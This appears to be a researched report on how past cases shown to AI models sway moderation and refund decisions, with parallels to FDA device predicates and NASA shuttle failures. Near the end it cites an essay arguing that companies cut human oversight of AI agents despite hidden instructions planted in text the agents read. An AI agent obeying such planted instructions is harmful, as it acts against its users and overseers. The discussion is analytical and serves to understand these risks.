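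Precedents can also make a model worse at telling harmful posts from harmless ones. Using a collection of offensive and inoffensive tweets, Mazzoni and Failla measured how often a model gives a randomly chosen offensive post a higher score than a randomly chosen inoffensive one. Guessing would achieve 50%. Showing the models five similar cases raised Jev's result from 79% to 82% but lowered Laya's from 80% to 70%. Laya started calling many more posts offensive, whether they were or not. A case library that improves one model may therefore not improve its replacement.

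Mazzoni and Failla also tested a text version of the Bluesky posts, with written descriptions in place of the images. This time the most similar cases helped: Jev's score on the same measure rose from 89% to 94%, and even Laya improved. The retrieved cases included both safe and unsafe posts, which fits the explanation that one-sided examples caused the problem in the earlier study. The result doesn't confirm that explanation, because the two studies also used different models, and here the same researchers labelled both the precedents and the answer key.

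Jev also reports how confident it is, which could help a company decide which posts to send to a person. On the Bluesky posts, it was at least 80% confident about 72% of them and matched the labels on 94% of those, compared with 87% overall. Laya was no more accurate when it was confident than when it wasn't. Even Jev's confidence indicates only how likely it is to match the label. If the people who labelled the posts shared a mistake, the model could repeat it with high confidence, and no person would check the decision.

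### What a set of cases leaves open

Better retrieval would not remove Caputo's objection that a set of decided cases doesn't settle which similarities between cases matter, and so can't settle how a model will extend them to a new case. Drawing on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, he points out that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others.

Suppose a case library contains two rulings. Ben kept the phone-scam warning although it included a caller's full script, and a colleague removed an advertisement for a scam script. Then someone posts a warning that includes a working link to a fraudulent website. One model might keep it because, like the first post, it is a warning. Another might remove it because the link, unlike a script, can harm a reader who clicks on it. Either decision would be consistent with the library. Adding more cases would settle this question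 but leave others open, and Caputo thinks covering nearly every possibility in advance is impractical.

Caputo is criticizing a related project by researchers at the University of Washington, where Chen and Zhang also worked, and he has since begun collaborating with them. The project starts with a few real cases. Experts say which features affect their judgment, such as the age of the people involved, and a language model writes new versions of each case that vary those features. Members of the public then judge how an AI model should respond to each version. If their answers change when an adult becomes a child, a model can learn that age matters. But it learns only about the features the experts thought of, and Caputo objects that this builds in their biases and leaves out other people's views of what is relevant.

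Caputo proposes to let the public choose the principles first. A language model would then write cases that test what a principle such as fairness means in practice, and people would say whether each case is an example of fairness and why. Sometimes people would agree on the answer but not on the principle behind it, which Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. Caputo thinks a model could treat such answers as fixed points. He also wants the public to discuss which similarities between cases should count, so that a model would learn from the reasoning about cases as well as from their outcomes.

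Chen and Zhang's system stores only outcomes, so recording reasons would add missing information. With a recorded reason, a model could tell whether Ben kept the post because it was a warning or because the script was harmless. But reasons also need interpreting. "It was a warning" doesn't settle whether a post that is mostly script still counts as a warning. Agreement is also most likely to break down in a new case when people reached it for different reasons, since those reasons may then support different answers.

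There is little evidence yet on whether the proposal would work. The closest evidence comes from Mazzoni and Failla, who gave Jev the same precedents with and without the text of the rules those precedents had broken. The rule text made almost no difference. On Facebook's policy, Jev scored 50.8% with it and 50.9% without it. However, a general rule doesn't explain why one particular case resembles another, and the test posts were of much the same kind as the precedents. A better test would give a model the same cases with and without people's reasons, then check which version better predicts those people's decisions on a kind of case the library doesn't contain.

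## What happens when a past decision shown to an AI model is wrong or out of date?

Most tests that show an AI model past cases treat the stored outcomes as correct. A company's real records will include wrong decisions and decisions based on rules the company has since changed. A model that relies on those records may repeat the mistakes. If the company then stores the model's decisions as new cases, later decisions will be based on the same mistakes.

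### Changing the outcome and the facts separately

A past case can influence a model through its facts or through its recorded decision. Yao and colleagues changed one at a time to separate the two effects. They paraphrased nine public policies on matters such as refunds and warranties, including ones from Airbnb, Apple and Best Buy, and wrote 310 requests with the help of an AI assistant. They gave each request to the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash four times and kept the 65 that it sometimes approved and sometimes denied.

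For each request, they wrote near-copies that differed in a few details. Three were weak cases, which the company should deny under the policy, and three were strong cases, which it should approve. They gave the model the policy, the borderline request, and either the three weak cases or the three strong ones. The three cases were all marked "approve", all marked "deny", or all shown without a decision.

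One request came from an Airbnb guest whose hot water ran out after about ten minutes of showering. The guest reported it on the first day, with a video. The policy covers an advertised amenity that doesn't work but excludes minor inconveniences, so either answer is defensible. In the weak cases, the shower head sprayed slightly to one side, the guests had used up the hot water by leaving a tap running for an hour, or the guest complained three weeks after leaving, with no evidence. In the strong cases, the host cancelled the day before, there was no hot water throughout a winter stay, or there was no running water.

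| Past cases shown to DeepSeek | Recorded decision | Approvals in six tries |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3 |
| Three weak cases | Deny | 0 |
| Three weak cases | Approve | 6 |
| Three weak cases | None | 6 |
| Three strong cases | None | 0 |

DeepSeek denied the request every time when shown correct denials on the weak cases, and approved it every time when shown false approvals on the same cases. It described having only ten minutes of hot water as a minor inconvenience, which it seems next to a flat with none at all. That would explain why the last two rows look backwards at first.

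Across all 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek's approval rate from 32.1% to 76.7% with weak cases and from 6.4% to 40.0% with strong ones, an average increase of 39.1 percentage points. The effect depended on the cases closely matching the request. When Yao and colleagues showed near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the increase shrank to 6.3 points, which could be due to chance.

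Warning the model reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. In a separate run, the effect was 39.0 points without a warning. It was 21.8 points when the model was told that the database might contain wrong decisions and that it should decide by the written criteria, and 29.1 points when it was told not to rely on recorded decisions. The difference between the two warnings may be chance. Neither warning gives the model a way to tell good records from bad ones, so either could weaken the influence of good records too.

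### Why the choice of model matters

Yao and colleagues gave the same requests to three Claude models from Anthropic and three GPT models from OpenAI. They also wrote a second set of near-copies, changing only the detail that made each request borderline. The table shows, in percentage points, how much approvals rose when the recorded decisions changed from "deny" to "approve", and how much approvals changed when strong cases replaced weak ones, with no decisions recorded on either.

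| Model | Recorded decisions, first set | Recorded decisions, second set | Facts, first set | Facts, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +39.1 | +51.9 | −23.8 | −12.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +28.2 | +31.3 | −22.1 | −13.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +11.0 | +23.1 | −27.2 | −31.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | −4.4 | −3.6 | −19.0 | −40.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +23.3 | +36.4 | −19.5 | −30.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | +3.8 | +2.3 | −12.8 | −25.1 |
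| GPT-6.1 Sol | −3.1 | −7.9 | −27.2 | −41.0 |

DeepSeek, Haiku, Sonnet and Luna followed the recorded decisions. Opus and Terra showed no clear effect, and Sol moved slightly away from the recorded decisions on the second set. In both the Claude and the GPT family, the smallest model followed the records most and the largest followed them least. Six models are too few to establish a rule, and models in a family differ in more than size.

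An average near zero can also hide opposite effects. On the second set, recorded approvals made Opus more likely to approve 11 requests and less likely to approve 20. Some of those shifts may be noise, because each model repeated each decision only a few times. Still, a company can't conclude from the average that a false record would never sway Opus.

Replacing Haiku with Opus would therefore change how much a company's old mistakes matter, which is another way for a new model to cause drift.

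### How correct precedents can mislead

Every model approved fewer requests after seeing strong cases than after seeing weak ones, although DeepSeek's result on the second set could be due to chance. Yao and colleagues offer two explanations, but their results don't settle which is right. A model might use the strong cases to identify what the request lacks, even if the policy doesn't require it. Or the request might look weaker by comparison, as an essay can look mediocre after an excellent one.

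This contrast can outweigh a correct recorded decision. DeepSeek approved 51.5% of the time when it saw no past cases, but only 40.0% when it saw three strong cases that had been correctly approved.

Next, Yao and colleagues let software choose the cases, as a company would. They put all 780 near-copies into a store and used a keyword search to pick the three closest to each request. Flipping every recorded decision in the store moved DeepSeek's decisions 24.9 points towards the false outcomes. When they removed the near-copies of the request itself, leaving only cases from other requests, the shift was still 15.6 points. Opus and Sol showed no detectable shift.

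However, those two models did worse with a correct store than with no store. Three people who had not helped write the materials judged 40 of the requests using only the written policy and agreed on an answer to each. Retrieved cases with correct decisions lowered Opus's agreement with these answers by 19.7 points and Sol's by 15.4. The contrast effect is a likely cause, since a model that gives little weight to the recorded decisions still reads the facts of those cases. Reversing the recorded decisions then raised Opus's agreement by 12.0 points, which is hard to explain and does not justify keeping false records.

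Lower agreement with the human answers doesn't necessarily mean more errors, because the policy didn't directly settle 35 of the 40 requests. But Sol matched those answers 94.9% of the time without past cases, so they were hardly arbitrary. A company that tests a model without a case library and then connects it to one may get worse decisions than the test suggested. Deleting the recorded decisions and keeping the facts wouldn't make the library neutral.

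The study's main limitation is that it used no real records. Yao and colleagues wrote the requests and past cases, and they chose requests that were borderline for DeepSeek. Most requests at a refund desk are presumably easier, so bad records would change a smaller share of decisions there. The past cases also included no reasons for the decisions. A recorded reason might have helped a model notice that an approval was false, or made the false approval more persuasive.

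### Earlier verdicts on the same item or in the same conversation

A model reviewing an appeal may see the original ruling on the same item. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of seeing an earlier decision, using 441 examples from a system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had supplied the correct label for each example, and an older AI classifier had mislabelled 222 of them. GPT-4.1, now an old model, corrected 48 of these errors when it saw only the message, but only 25 when it also saw the classifier's wrong label.

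False labels could also turn correct judgments into wrong ones. Working alone, GPT-4.1 was right on 167 of the other 219 examples. When Kapetanovic and colleagues added a false earlier label, it switched to that label on 17 of those 167.

A warning to disregard earlier verdicts worked well on these 219 examples, where accuracy with the warning was 74.4% whether or not the model saw a false label. But the warning failed in a separate test in which GPT-4.1 scored a text from 0 to 5. Seeing a low earlier score reduced the model's own score by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. A company would therefore have to test any warning on its own task. It is safer to hide the earlier verdict until the model has given its answer, just as human reviewers can avoid an informational cascade by writing down their own view first.

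Verdicts on other items can also affect a model's decision. Companies sometimes put many items through a single conversation to save money. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, tested whether this matters by asking 12 models yes-or-no questions about computer code, forum comments and meals. Each question came either in a fresh conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions with their answers. In most tests, the earlier answers were nearly all "yes" or nearly all "no".

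The earlier answers changed the probability of a given verdict by about five percentage points on average. The effect was roughly twice as large on items where the model's answers already varied from one try to the next, and five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty. All the earlier answers were correct, so even a record without mistakes can make a model inconsistent. The evidence is weakest for forum comments, where the shift might be due to chance. Temkit recommends a fresh conversation for each item, at least where a wrong verdict would have serious consequences.

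### Editing the case library when the policy changes

When a company changes its policy, many of its old decisions become misleading even though they were right at the time. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a moderation system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that deals with this by keeping the policy almost entirely in the case library.

A specially trained model turns each post into a short structured description. The description quotes the riskiest phrases word for word and states the main claim, the topic and the type of expression. The software then finds the 16 most similar descriptions in a library of 40,000 past cases. Each case has its own similarity threshold, and if the new post meets it, the case counts as one vote for its recorded decision. The decision with the most votes wins. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a person.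 Chen and Zhang's Case Law Grounding also used a vote, but a reviewer or a model first picked out the relevant cases.

Suppose eleven cases qualify to vote on a post about a painful break-up. Seven are labelled "mid-risk" and four "safe", so the post counts as mid-risk. The company then exempts posts that only express sadness about a relationship, and moderators relabel four of the seven mid-risk cases as safe. The same post now gets eight votes for "safe" and three for "mid-risk", so it counts as safe, although nobody retrained a model or rewrote an instruction.

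Lu and colleagues collected 50,000 public posts related to hostility between men and women, and set aside 5,000 to test the systems. Twenty moderators sorted the posts into safe, low-risk, mid-risk and high-risk. To simulate a policy change, experts wrote four exemptions, including one for sadness about relationships and one for factual discussion of a single person. The exemptions changed the correct labels of 10,000 posts.

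Chen, Shen and colleagues built one of the rival systems, Class-RAG, at Meta (*Class-RAG*, 2024). It retrieves the two closest safe examples and the two closest unsafe ones, and a trained model makes the decision. The table gives precision, calculated for each risk level and then averaged with equal weight.

| System | Average precision before the change | Average precision after | Mid-risk precision before | Mid-risk precision after |
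|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw, edited library | 84.6% | 82.9% | 84.8% | 80.4% |
| Class-RAG | 79.5% | 66.0% | 78.5% | 62.3% |
| Model trained on labelled posts | 77.2% | 65.1% | 76.3% | 61.1% |
| General model shown cases from a frozen library | 64.9% | 54.1% | 64.6% | 47.6% |
| General model shown no cases | 49.8% | 45.9% | 52.0% | 39.7% |

CaseLaw lost less than two points of average precision, while the system with the frozen library lost almost eleven. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing the library, because the frozen system also differed in using a general language model to read the retrieved cases and decide. It did much worse than CaseLaw even before the policy changed, although both started with the same cases. Lu and colleagues didn't test CaseLaw with a frozen library. The model that saw no cases also lost 12.3 points of mid-risk precision, compared with 17.0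 for the model with frozen cases. If the model without cases had received the new policy, outdated cases can explain only part of the frozen system's fall.

The comparison with Class-RAG and the trained model has a different problem. CaseLaw is the only system Lu and colleagues describe as receiving the revised labels. They don't say whether they updated Class-RAG's library or retrained the other model, and the results suggest they did neither. A system that kept applying the old policy would get the changed fifth of the posts wrong, except where its mistakes under that policy happened to match the new labels. Before the change, Class-RAG correctly identified 78.6% of posts, averaged over the four risk levels. Four-fifths of that is about 63%, close to the 66.1% it scored after the change.

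If the rivals did keep the old labels, most of CaseLaw's lead after the change comes from having the right labels and is little evidence that voting helps. A fair test would give the same revised labels to every system that can use them. Class-RAG can, because Chen and colleagues designed it so that changes to its library take effect within minutes or hours, whereas retraining takes days or weeks. CaseLaw's lead of about five points over Class-RAG before the change is better evidence for its method.

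The result still shows that a company can edit a large library and keep most of its accuracy, at least when the edits are complete. In the test, moderators had already supplied a revised label for every post. In ordinary use, Xiaohongshu has to find the affected cases with keyword and similarity searches, and moderators then check what the searches return. Any case the searches miss will keep counting in favor of the old policy.

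### Copies of a mistake

Voting also makes a library vulnerable to repetition. Suppose a moderator wrongly removes a warning about phone scams, and the library stores that removal along with the removals of nine reposts. When the same text turns up again, those ten cases can win a vote among sixteen cases, even though they may all reflect one person's judgment, as in an informational cascade.

Lu and colleagues warn that near-identical cases can multiply labelling errors in this way. When they kept the library at 40,000 cases and raised the share with a near-duplicate from zero to 75%, the average F1 score fell from 83.8% to 69.5%. A library of only 5,000 cases scored 72.3%, so the copies seem to have done harm rather than just failing to help. The test doesn't show how much of the harm came from repeated labelling errors, because copies can also crowd out other relevant cases.

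An unbalanced library caused similar damage. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, the average F1 score fell to 69.3%. A platform that mostly stores its removals could create this imbalance unintentionally.

Xiaohongshu adds cases to the library from its daily moderation logs. Moderators check a sample from each batch and admit the batch if they agree with at least 95% of the labels. A library of 40,000 cases could meet this standard, which is high by the usual measures of agreement between reviewers, and still contain 2,000 wrong labels. The library also helped to decide the new cases, so they aren't fully independent of the old ones. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same loop in AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. If an agent copies an error from a stored example and then saves its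 own work as a new example, the error can spread to later tasks.

### Deleting a bad precedent or marking it as superseded

Some agents store general lessons as well as individual cases, and a lesson can be wrong even when the record behind it is accurate. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave 11 models simulated tasks with two tools to choose from, one with a clearly better success record. The better tool then failed once by chance, and the model wrote a lesson from the failure. In a fresh session, the same model saw the full success record along with its lesson. It chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it saw an irrelevant note instead.

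The Claude and GPT models showed little or none of this effect. Across all the models, the rate fell to 3.1% when Nakayashiki gave the same instruction after successes and failures and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. A policy team could take the same precautions before it bases a rule on one embarrassing case.

Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that records of work done under a faulty rule remain in memory, and an agent that later draws lessons from them may write the same rule again. The phone-scam company would have this problem if it dropped its unwritten rule against scripts but kept its records of a year of removals. A new reviewer or model could reasonably infer from those records that the company bans scripts.

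Wang and colleagues found that agents generally did better when they kept records of past tasks but wrote new guidance for each task and discarded it afterwards. On simulated household tasks, one model succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its guidance and 26.7% when it stored the guidance for reuse. A second model succeeded 96.0% and 92.7% of the time, respectively. This is good evidence that stored rules can hurt performance on such tasks. The evidence that deleted errors regenerate is weaker, because it rests on correlations between earlier and later rules.

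A company can instead keep the old decision and mark it as superseded. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, tested five models on 59 passages of European Union law with errors that had since been officially corrected. When shown both versions and asked which one applies, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. When each version carried its date and a label showing whether it was the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly at least 99% of the time, and the smallest did so 65% of the time.

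Those labels almost reveal the answer, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops related tools. But the result suggests why a specific mark might work better than the general warnings Yao and colleagues tried, since it identifies which record to discount. Neither study tested such marks on a library of past decisions. A mark would also leave the facts of the old case in view, and facts alone swayed every Claude and GPT model Yao and colleagues tested. If a superseded case no longer helps with new decisions, a company could archive it for staff and remove it from what the model retrieves.

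## What happened when medical devices and space shuttles were approved by comparison with earlier ones?

A company can remove a bad precedent from its own case library. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether medical devices may go on sale, has had less freedom to do this, because the law has let manufacturers rely on earlier devices even after those devices failed patients. Managers at NASA, the American space agency, came to treat each shuttle's safe return as a reason to launch the next one with the same faults, although no law forced them to follow precedent.

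### Comparing a device with its predecessor

Congress set up the present system for medical devices in 1976. Class I covers low-risk devices such as toothbrushes, class II moderate-risk ones such as infusion pumps, and class III includes high-risk implants. Congress intended class III devices to go through premarket approval, which requires clinical data from the manufacturer. A shorter route, called 510(k) after a section of the law, only requires the manufacturer to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, which regulators call the predicate.

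Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, explain that when FDA clears a device through the 510(k) route, it concludes only that the device is no less safe and no less effective than an earlier one, called its predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older device, and so on back to devices from before 1976. Many of these predicates were never assessed for safety and effectiveness. Congress also let class III devices use the 510(k) route temporarily, and in 1990 it told FDA to set a schedule for ending this. At the end of 2012, 19 types of class III device could still use the route.

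Each comparison allows some difference, and the differences can add up, as when 10% steps raised a committee's permitted risk to 2.6 times its original level. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* calls this kind of drift "predicate creep", in which successive devices have slightly different materials or power sources, or treat different parts of the body.

A single weakly documented device can have many descendants. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the public evidence for 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two dated from before 1976, and FDA's database contained no summary for another six. The summaries for the other three mentioned laboratory tests without giving results, and presented no clinical data. FDA may have seen more evidence than it published, but a surgeon could not have checked whether it had.

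### The ASR hip

In July 2008 FDA cleared the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball turns in a metal cup. Its manufacturer, DePuy, had not done a clinical study. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), FDA accepted that the surface, the metal-on-metal joint and the size of the ball each resembled a feature of an earlier device, although the ball was larger. But no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a "split predicate". A judge could have declined to treat any of the earlier devices as a precedent, because none of them showed how the combination would behave.

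Ardaugh and colleagues traced the hip's ancestry through 95 devices over more than five decades, including 52 versions of the cup. The chain went back to three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Evidence from patients had already shown that people who received these hips were much more likely to need another operation, and manufacturers had discontinued all three for that reason long before 2008.

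FDA could not simply disregard predicates like these. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran its device centre, said in 2012 that the centre had to accept an eligible predicate unless FDA or a court had ordered the older device off the market. If a manufacturer voluntarily withdrew a device that had failed, the device remained available as a precedent because nobody had overruled the decision to allow it.

The first public warning about the ASR came two months after the American clearance, when Australia's national register of joint replacements reported an unusually high rate of repeat surgery. DePuy recalled the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand". In 2010 the register for England and Wales reported that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all artificial hips, and DePuy recalled the device worldwide. FDA ordered the makers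 of metal-on-metal hips to run follow-up studies of patients only after that recall, in May 2011, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

Ardaugh and colleagues think a clinical trial might have revealed the problem before the hip went on sale, since it was visible in the Australian register after nine months. A small trial might have missed it, because a national register covers far more patients than most trials, but would still have tested the actual combination of parts.

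### AI devices and their predicates

Most AI-based medical devices in the United States have also come through 510(k). *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger, 2023) traced the predicates of those that FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third originated from devices without AI. The AI's task often changed along the chain, especially in radiology. In a hypothetical example, software that measures an organ could be the predicate for software that measures a growth, which could be the predicate for software that decides which patients a doctor sees first. Muehlematter and colleagues found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI itself, but many of the devices were very new at the time.

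The pattern has continued with AI devices. In *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) examined all 168 AI devices that FDA authorised in 2024, of which 159 came through 510(k). Manufacturers cited 141 different main predicates. Fifty of these contained no AI, and all but four had come through 510(k) themselves. The median predicate had been on the market for only 2.2 years, which leaves little time for slowly developing problems to appear before the next device relies on it.

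Recalls are a rough measure of how such devices perform. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled. Some were recalled more than once, and 43% of all the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the figure for 510(k) devices in general. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

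The newest study makes that link look less certain. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found that 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. But the devices also differed in other ways. Those that combined software with hardware had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out there being no difference.

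Neither recall study compared devices by the length of their chain of predicates or by whether the predicate contained AI. The studies offer some support for testing devices on patients, but they can't show that a long series of comparisons makes a device worse. A recall also requires someone to notice a fault, and when software misses a tumour, the error may look like an ordinary missed diagnosis. Direct evidence of benefit is rare. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reported in August 2026 that researchers had found tests of patient outcomes for only three of 1,357 authorised AI devices.

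### The case for 510(k)

The main practical argument for the 510(k) route is speed. In 2024, FDA took a median of 151 days to clear an AI device through 510(k), compared with 372 days through De Novo, a route for new kinds of device with no suitable predicate. Part of the difference is presumably because the De Novo devices were unfamiliar. But if a manufacturer has only improved the casing of an infusion pump, repeating a clinical trial would delay the improvement and probably produce no new information.

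Most devices cleared by comparison with earlier ones are never recalled. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* covers 48,376 devices that FDA cleared between 2008 and 2023, and its figures imply that about 11% were recalled. Of the 3,194 plastic surgery devices, only 11 had a recall in the most serious category.

More demanding review doesn't guarantee fewer recalls either. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) found that devices with premarket approval had 2.7 times the recall risk of 510(k) devices at any given time, and 7.3 times the risk of a high-risk recall. Premarket approval deals with more dangerous devices, so this doesn't mean 510(k) review is safer, but it does show that clinical data can't replace monitoring after release. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reached a similar conclusion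 from a 2026 study in which more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the past decade had serious recalls. The recalled devices had no consistent features that a regulator could have used to identify them beforehand.

These figures support using 510(k) for small changes to devices that work. They are much less reassuring about a device like the ASR, which combined features in a new way and had predecessors that failed. An average recall rate does not help FDA tell the two situations apart.

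### Reforms and their present status

Some reforms would limit which precedents a manufacturer may use. A 2012 law gave FDA some power to deal with withdrawn predicates, though less directly than campaigners wanted, and it did not create the public database of withdrawn devices they asked for. In 2023 FDA issued three draft guidance documents, which according to MedTech Dive covered choosing predicates, using clinical data and testing implants. *CDRH Looks Ahead With FY 2025 Proposed Guidance Agenda*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, explains that the draft on predicates would advise manufacturers against citing a device with known safety problems or a design-related recall. However, this advice concerns the predicate a manufacturer cites, and the ASR's discontinued ancestors were further back in the chain.

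FDA has not hurried to finish these documents, and even the final versions would be nonbinding recommendations. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed all three as "under construction", below two lists of higher-priority documents. In October, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the top priorities for fiscal 2027 included final guidance on AI-enabled devices and a first draft on generative AI.

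Another reform replaces the predicate with a fixed standard. Citeline's *Standards, Not Predicates Emphasized In Finalized Alternative 510(k) Pathway* describes a version of 510(k) in which manufacturers can show that a device meets agreed performance standards instead of comparing it directly with an older one. This prevents drift, as comparing every product with the original would, provided the standard covers whatever might go wrong. The new version extends an existing "abbreviated" form of 510(k), and only 2 of the 159 AI devices cleared in 2024 used that form.

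FDA can also approve some changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan in which the manufacturer specifies the updates it expects to make to its algorithm. Almarie and colleagues found such plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024. A plan sets a limit on gradual change at the start, before anything depends on the updates.

### The O-rings on Challenger

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Under the original design, hot gas should never have damaged them. When engineers first found erosion, they concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and NASA kept flying while they worked on a fix. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which investigated a later shuttle disaster, wrote in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that this first decision "established a precedent for accepting, rather than eliminating, these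 technical deviations".

After that, engineers could treat further erosion as evidence that the joint was behaving as predicted. If a shuttle returned safely with worse damage than before, they added that damage to what they called their experience base and used it to justify the next flight. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the Challenger accident, named this process the "normalization of deviance". People gradually come to regard a departure from what the design allows as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it.

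This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. NASA held a formal review before every launch and repeatedly accepted the erosion as a known risk. It assessed each incident separately, and flights without damage came in between, so the trend was harder to see.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad. Hot gas got past the first O-ring in one joint and reached the backup. Engineers initially saw this as a strong warning, but later reasoned that the backup was undamaged and that such cold was unlikely to return. They also realised they needed data on how the seals behaved in the cold, but gave collecting it little priority.

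A year later, the weather was cold again the night before Challenger was due to launch. Some engineers argued for a delay, saying the temperature distinguished this launch from the earlier ones, but they had no test data to show how much the temperature mattered. Managers went ahead, the joint failed and all seven people on board died.

### Foam on Columbia

NASA repeated the pattern with the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris because the shuttle's heat-shield tiles were so fragile that a thumbnail could mark them. But foam came off on most flights. The largest pieces came from a ramp near the struts that joined the tank to the shuttle. The table shows how NASA's response to foam loss and tile damage changed.

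| Flight | Damage or foam loss | NASA's response |
|---|---|---|
| April 1981, the first flight | Debris damaged more than 300 tiles | Engineers said they would have struggled to clear the flight had they known |
| June 1983 | A 19-by-12-inch piece came off the ramp | Opened a formal anomaly, closed it after repairing the tiles |
| June 1992 | A 26-by-10-inch piece came off | One office called it an accepted risk, another said it was not a safety issue |
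| April 1993 | Debris damaged a large area of tile | Called it "in-family", meaning within past experience |
| October 2002 | A 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece came off and hit a booster | Opened no anomaly, asked for a study |

Opening a formal anomaly required NASA to fix the problem or show that it was harmless before the next launch. In 1983, staff met this requirement by repairing the damaged tiles, without correcting what made the foam come off. In 2002, managers rejected a recommendation to open an anomaly, and the deadline for the study slipped until after the next two flights.

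At a review that October, managers heard that foam had never caused dangerous damage in 112 flights and that the chance of losing foam from the ramp was "no higher/no lower than previous flights". The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that it would have been equally accurate to say the chance was just as high as before. A separate safety report put the chance that no foam would come off that area at 99%. The Board later found that foam had come off there on 7 of the 72 flights with good enough pictures, about 10%.

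The safe landings were also weak evidence that the foam was harmless. By October 2002 NASA knew of four flights on which the ramp had lost foam. If each such loss had a one-in-ten chance of destroying the shuttle, all four flights would still have landed safely about 66% of the time (0.9⁴).

On the second of the two flights, in January 2003, foam hit Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers were worried, but managers did not ask for pictures of the shuttle in orbit or have the crew inspect it. Columbia broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. NASA had a better precedent from 1988, when debris knocked a tile off the shuttle Atlantis and mission control immediately asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera. Atlantis's commander believed that only a thick metal plate under the missing tile might have prevented a burn-through. The Board saw NASA's failure to use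 this experience as a sign of poor institutional memory.

The Board also found that NASA's procedures required engineers to update their analysis of a hazard when they changed the design, but not when the existing design behaved unexpectedly.

### Objections to the idea of normalised deviance

The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger inquiry, compared launching shuttles with known faults to playing Russian roulette. His comparison implies that managers knowingly risked lives, whereas in Vaughan's account they had stopped seeing the danger. The Columbia Board agreed with Vaughan and thought Feynman's comparison could be made only in hindsight. But some engineers did see the danger before Challenger, and they recorded their growing concern in a series of documents. Normalised deviance describes the managers who overruled them better than it describes NASA as a whole. It fits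 Columbia more closely, since the Board found no similar record of growing concern about foam in the years before that flight.

Schedule pressure is another possible explanation. In late 2002, a delay would have kept astronauts on the International Space Station beyond their 180-day limit and could have postponed the addition of a new section. Managers may have accepted the foam loss because they needed to launch, and used past flights to justify it. The Board considered the schedule and budget as influential as the official definitions of risk. However, NASA stopped flying for months over other faults, such as damaged wiring, despite similar pressure. This suggests that the reviewers' classification of foam loss as routine mattered.

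Both histories end in disaster, so they can't show how dangerous it usually is for an organisation to accept small departures from its design. Such decisions will often be right, and nobody writes an accident report when they are. A researcher estimating the danger would also have to count the accepted faults that never hurt anyone. The Board had adopted Vaughan's term, so its report applies her theory and doesn't test it independently. It also insisted that people remain responsible for their own decisions, though some readers may think the theory excuses individuals by blaming the organisation.

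The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in a December 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies let AI agents take consequential actions even though the underlying models don't reliably follow instructions, particularly when an attacker has hidden instructions in text the agent reads. Usually nothing goes wrong, so companies reduce human oversight and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. This argument from analogy is plausible, but Rehberger did not measure how much oversight companies had dropped, or whether earlier successes were the reason.

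### When AI releases are comparable

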